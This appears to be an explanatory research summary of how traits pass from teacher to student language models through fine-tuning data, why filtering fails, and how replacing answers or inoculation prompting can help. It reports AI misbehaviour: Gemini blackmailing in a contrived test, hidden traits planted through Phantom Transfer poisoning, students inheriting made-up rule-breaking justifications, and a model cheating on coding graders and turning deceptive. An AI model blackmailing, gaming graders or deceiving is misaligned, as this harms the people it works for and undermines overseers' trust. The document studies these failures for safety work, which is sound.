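Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the teacher and student share a starting point and the teacher has moved only slightly from it, a small step of training the student on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, by Chauhan and Shah, describes the same dependence in small image networks. Students learned to recognise handwritten digits from a teacher's responses to pure noise, but only when the two networks had the same starting values.

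Subliminal learning is therefore a concern for developers who train a new model on the outputs of a closely related one, but it is a much weaker explanation for traits that pass between unrelated models.

### Traits that Gemini inherits

In 2026, Google DeepMind investigated which training stage gives its Gemini models their safety-relevant behaviour. The team fine-tuned versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, using Gemini's usual examples, and skipped reinforcement learning. These models behaved very much like the finished ones on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, a coding task that allows cheating and 50,000 anonymised user prompts.

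The researchers had not expected this, and they warn that it may not hold for other models or for future versions of Gemini. The result also doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as the original source of a trait, since a teacher model that acquired a trait that way can pass it on through its answers. Reflection AI reports a different pattern for Beam. The fine-tuned model gave a good idea of which behaviours to expect, but reinforcement learning could dramatically change how common they were.

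Google DeepMind then tried to trace three unwanted traits to their source. Gemini sometimes expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. It also expresses doubt that the year is 2026, and it blackmails someone in a highly contrived test. Filtering the fine-tuning data had been surprisingly ineffective at removing such traits, so the team kept the prompts and changed the answers.

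The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning set and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on answers from different teacher models. The student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers showed both the date confusion and the tendency to blackmail, while the one trained on Olmo's original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, showed neither. Students trained on answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 also tended to resemble their teachers. Distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed and depended little on which model had answered them.

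Small groups of prompts turned out to control two of the traits. For date confusion, the group was the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail it was the 540 where an answer involved role-play. The pattern was the same for both:

| Answers to the small group | Answers to all other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | appears |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | disappears |
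| none (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | remains |
| none (prompts dropped) | Olmo's | does not appear |

An ordinary filter finds the suspicious examples and deletes them, but the trait remains (third row). Training on the same examples with different answers can remove the trait (second row).

The blackmail results are less clear than those for date confusion. Olmo itself seldom notices the opportunity for blackmail, so its low rate may reflect limited ability rather than good conduct. Almost every change to the data also changed the blackmail rate. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts, less than 1% of the set, raised the rate. Those prompts were probably requests that a model had refused.

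### Filters that do no better than chance

Rosser and Lee, in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (2026), tested filters on more ordinary habits. They fine-tuned the midtrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 25,000 examples from the model's usual fine-tuning set, training only a small set of added parameters to save compute. They picked seven behaviours that were stronger after fine-tuning, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid.

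For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with several attribution methods, including EK-FAC, a language model that read and scored each example, and a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They then deleted the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For nearly every behaviour, this worked no better than deleting examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% that ranked highest left the model's habit of using such phrases as strong as before. Removing the bold markers from the training text did not reduce the model's use of bold either.

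Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Filtering reduced refusals, and a model trained only on coding problems did not learn to refuse, although it did learn most of the other behaviours. Adding the highest-ranked examples to the coding set restored refusals.

The filters were not simply broken. Rosser and Lee also tested them on a set with a known cause, which combined 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on all of it produced misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Each method then removed 6,000 examples:

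| Method | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of internal activity | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0% |

This problem was far easier because half the set was bad, all the bad examples had one subject, and the judge could delete nearly all of them. The table also shows that catching more bad examples doesn't guarantee a better model. EK-FAC caught slightly more than the comparison of internal activity but left twice as much misalignment.

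One reader of the study objected that its title was misleading, and Rosser and Lee agreed that their results do not apply to filtering pretraining data, where O'Brien and colleagues had removed dangerous biology with some success. Another tried to reproduce the result for bold type and found that removing bold from the right examples did help. However, that reader's model already used bold in 69% of answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original study, so fine-tuning would account for much less of the bold type. The reader also warned that this quick check might contain mistakes. Others pointed out that Olmo's midtraining data already include much of the same kind of material as its fine-tuning set. Rosser and Lee had therefore repeated part of the work from a version without midtraining, where filtering worked somewhat better but still not well.

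### GhostBusters

Remedies are easier to compare in a controlled case where the hidden trait is known. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) used a dataset of this kind called Phantom Transfer. A teacher model told to admire something, such as Ronald Reagan, answers ordinary prompts. A student model trained on those answers shows the same admiration, even when a filter has first removed every explicit reference to Reagan. The dataset also includes a clean version of each answer, written by a teacher model without the instruction.

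The team's method GradDiff can identify the hidden trait even when the user doesn't know in advance what to look for. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, gives results for removing the trait. Replacing 1% of the poisoned answers with their clean versions reduced how often the student mentioned the subject from 63% to 31% when the answers were chosen with a new method called SwapMagic. The rate was 37% with MAGIC, an accurate but compute-intensive attribution method, and 61% with random choices. Replacing answers generally worked better than deleting them. SwapMagic was also the best way to choose which poisoned answers to put into a clean set.

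These figures are second-hand, and Barlark adds that the researchers consider the test unrealistically easy. In practice, developers seldom have a clean version of every answer. The finding that replacing works better than deleting is easier to trust, because it matches what Google DeepMind found with natural traits.

### Why deleting examples fails

The simplest explanation is that filters miss mild examples. An answer may show a trait too faintly for a judge to flag, and thousands of these add up. Gemini's tendency to role-play fits this explanation, since role-played answers contain no blackmail but may encourage the behaviour that leads to it. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026) also fits. The teacher tended to favour gambles and to make up justifications for breaking a rule against them. Its students learned to do this too, even from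 dilemmas in which either choice was allowed, so none of the examples broke a rule. But mild examples cannot easily explain why training on coding problems alone gave Olmo a liberal lean.

Subliminal learning, in which unrelated data carries a trait between related models through hidden signals, may add to the problem, but it can't be the main cause in Google DeepMind's experiments or Koghuashvili's. Google DeepMind's teacher and student had different starting points, and Koghuashvili's result held when students from the Gemma and Llama families learned from a Qwen teacher. Gemini's students also differed from their teacher, showing less date confusion and more blackmail.

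Another explanation is that the model infers a persona. It learned to imitate many characters during pretraining, and fine-tuning indicates which one the assistant is. The model then also picks up the traits that usually go with that character. This would account for emergent misalignment and for the habits Olmo learned from coding problems. It would also explain why replacing answers works when deleting them doesn't, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates.

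Suppose fine-tuning selects between a persona that doubts the date and one that does not. Each of 700 answers about dates shifts the log-odds by 0.02 towards the persona of the teacher that wrote it, and each of 9,300 other answers shifts them by 0.001. If Gemini wrote all the answers, the total is 14 + 9.3 = 23.3 in favour of doubt. Deleting the date answers leaves 9.3, which still overwhelmingly favours doubt. Replacing them with Olmo's gives −14 + 9.3 = −4.7, which favours the persona that does not doubt the date. The same calculation reproduces the other two rows of the table.

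This calculation predicts a sudden switch, but in the real models date confusion changed smoothly as the team replaced random answers. And if all of Gemini's traits belonged to a single persona, they should have risen and fallen together, but distress did not follow the other two. A looser version of the persona explanation, in which a model combines many partly separate characteristics, fits the results better but is harder to disprove.

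Finally, the behaviour may exist before fine-tuning begins. Olmo's midtrained version often fails to stay on task, so it can appear to lack habits that it already has. When Rosser and Lee started its reasoning with the word "Okay", it became more like the fine-tuned model on every behaviour. The difference disappeared on several of them, but gaps remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal. Fine-tuning had mainly made the model act as an assistant more reliably, and filtering the fine-tuning examples could not remove habits that those examples had not taught. This explanation fails for Gemini's date confusion and blackmail, because the same pretrained model had neither trait after training on Olmo's answers.

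The best explanation therefore differs by trait. Generic chatbot habits were mostly present before fine-tuning, refusal comes from recognisable examples in the fine-tuning data, and date confusion and blackmail come from the teacher's answers, though nobody has fully traced how.

Some traits don't pass from teacher to student. Yu and colleagues' Chinese teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was 45 points more censored on questions sensitive in China than on matched control questions, but students trained on its financial answers were no more censored than the American model they started from. However, Rosser and colleagues cite experiments by Arthur Conmy in which political censorship did transfer. The difference may lie in the students and the prompts, as training on financial calculations may do little to change behaviour already established by a full course of fine-tuning.

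### Changing examples instead of deleting them

If the remaining data fill the gap left by deleted examples, a developer can instead keep the prompts and change what the model learns from them. The most direct way is to have another teacher answer the prompts that matter. This requires finding those prompts and a teacher that lacks the trait but is otherwise good enough. The new teacher may pass on other unwanted traits, so the developer has to test for those too.

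A second way is to add the reasons for good behaviour to the answers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic first trained a model on answers in which the assistant behaved well in situations much like their tests. This reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the answers so that the assistant also thought through its values and why they mattered, the rate fell to 3%. The prompts and the final choices were much the same, so the added reasoning must account for most of the difference.

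Training on near copies of a test may improve behaviour only on that test, so the team also tried examples that looked nothing like it. In these, a user describes their ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, and no AI has an incentive to do anything wrong. A model trained on about 3 million tokens of this material did as well on the original tests as one trained on the near copies. This is better evidence that the model learned something general, though the tests were still artificial and the company was assessing its own training.

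Developers can also leave a bad answer unchanged and rewrite the prompt. In Betley and colleagues' control experiment, training on insecure code caused no wider misbehaviour when the user in the training data had asked for such code. "Inoculation prompting" uses the same effect. The training prompts openly request the unwanted behaviour, and the developer leaves the request out when the model is in use. In 2025, Anthropic applied the method to reinforcement learning in which a model had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become deceptive and uncooperative in other settings. When the prompts said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely went away. The method therefore limits the spread of unwanted behaviour but doesn't remove the behaviour itself, so developers who want to stop the cheating still have to fix the grader.
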